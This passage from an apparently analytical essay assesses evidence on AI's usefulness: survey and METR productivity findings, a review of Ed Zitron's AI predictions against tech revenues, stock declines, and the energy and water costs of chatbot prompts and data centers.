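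Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to be speeding up the early stages of research and leaving more to test in the laboratory, so the time saved may not lead to an equal increase in completed research.

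The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, from a survey partly run by a company that sells AI, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it, assigned at random. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Those tools are obsolete, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to treat the survey's figure as rough. Still, the error would have to be much larger for AI to be useless when half the sample uses it daily.

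In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reviewed the forecasts of Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across. Zitron writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, and his case against AI is largely financial. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's revenue grew 15% in 2025, and Microsoft's grew 17%.

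Zitron also said that Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. As Luu points out, this prediction conflicts with the previous one, because a company desperate enough to put AI everywhere should have no trouble finding users for it. In January 2026 Zitron said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", a period in which METR's time horizons had grown several times over. (Luu doesn't rely on that measure and has called it meaningless.)

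Luu's method was informal. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without asking for bad ones, read or skimmed the posts, and dropped any predictions that were impossible to test or almost bound to come true. For example, he left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but a company that spends more than it earns has few other choices. Luu knew whose predictions he was scoring, and he expects his own post to contain several errors. But the revenue figures are easy to check and don't depend on how he chose the list.

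We can't judge how accurate the left is from one skeptic's record. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (2026), Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, complains that the media keep using Zitron as their AI skeptic when better critics are available. Heer's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* lists criticisms that Heer thinks are sound, such as bugs in AI-written code, the repetition of stereotypes and the ease of producing junk articles. These criticisms could all be true even if AI is useful, and White, who warned against dismissing AI, made some similar complaints.

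Zitron may yet be right that investors have spent too much. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. These declines are some evidence for a bubble but not proof, because investors were also worried about financing and new limits on data center construction.

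A fall in AI companies' share prices isn't evidence that AI is useless, because a share's price depends on the profit investors expect, not on how much customers benefit. Suppose a chatbot saves an office worker $200 worth of time a month. If only one company sells such a chatbot, it might charge $100 and make its investors rich. If five companies sell equally good ones, competition might push the price down to $5, leaving the worker $195 better off and the investors with very little. Luu similarly argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, the existing models would still bring about a good deal of change, but different people would make the money.

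### Environmental cost

The environmental argument against AI comes in two forms, as the political writer Yascha Mounk notes in an interview, *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026). Some people feel that each question they ask a chatbot makes them complicit in environmental damage. Others conclude that AI can't transform anything because the water or power will run out first, and only this second form is AI dismissal.

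Masley, an independent writer whose subjects include AI safety and data centers, mostly answers the first. He says a chatbot question that needs a web search uses about as much energy as running a microwave for one second. He estimates that someone would have to send 200 to 1,000 such prompts every day to raise their carbon emissions by 1%, and probably thousands to raise their water use by 1%.

Google's figures support him. In August 2025 the company reported that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water. That is close to the 0.28 watt-hours a 1,000-watt microwave uses in one second. The table compares the electricity and water used by 50 prompts a day, or 18,250 a year, with an average American household's use. The household figures are roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and the Environmental Protection Agency's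 figure of 300 gallons of water a day.

| | One prompt | 50 a day for a year | Household in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 4.4 kWh | 10,500 kWh | 0.04% |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 4.7 liters | 414,000 liters | 0.001% |

That is under four hours of the household's electricity and about six minutes of its water.

Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, has criticized Google for leaving out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), which Ren co-wrote, counts that water and estimates that GPT-3 used half a liter for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers. That is about 40 to 190 times Google's figure per prompt, though GPT-3 is a much older model. The dispute over accounting is real, but even at the paper's rate, 50 prompts a day would use 180 to 910 liters a year, at most 0.2% of the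 household's water.

Agents can use far more energy than a median chatbot prompt. Masley says they now account for most of AI's energy use, and gives the example of someone who has forty of them spend a day building a game. According to the headline on Udinmwen's article, top researchers run up computing bills of $23,000 a day with their coding agents. If only 1% of that paid for electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would buy 2,300 kilowatt-hours, more than a fifth of what the household uses in a year. These are extreme users, and the 1% is only an assumption, but a median prompt's energy use clearly can't be used to estimate theirs.

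Chatbot prompts don't explain data centers' total electricity use. If a billion people each sent 50 prompts a day at Google's rate of electricity use per prompt, they would use 4.4 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that the world's data centers had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Most of that electricity goes to other uses, including ordinary computing such as video and file storage, as well as training models and running agents.

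The United States has a bigger share of the problem. In a December 2024 report for the Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. The top of that range would be a serious problem for anyone trying to close gas plants, but it wouldn't physically stop AI, so it doesn't support the second form of the argument.

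Masley argues that any industry with hundreds of millions of users produces shocking totals, so people should compare AI with other industries before they worry. This advice is useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but less useful to a government deciding whether to approve a gas plant, because the plant's emissions are the same however many users they are divided among. Johnson's objection to calling AI an environmental scourge is therefore much easier to defend for one person's prompts than for the building boom.

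Averages also hide local differences. Ren and colleagues found that the same computation can need very different amounts of water depending on where and when a company runs it. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to records reported by The Oregonian. Residents there have more reason to care about data centers' water use than people in a large, rainy city do.

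Electricity prices depend on whether the local grid has power to spare. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available when needed. When PJM expects more demand, the auction price rises, and customers pay it whether or not they use AI. The price for 2025–26 was about nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centers, including some not yet built.

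Elsewhere, new demand can make electricity cheaper. Much of a utility's cost is for wires and plants it has to pay for anyway, and a large new customer can cover part of that cost. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in average prices. But a grid can run out of spare capacity, as PJM's auctions show, and new plants and lines then have to be paid for. State regulators can make data center companies pay for much of this or let utilities spread the cost across everyone's bills.
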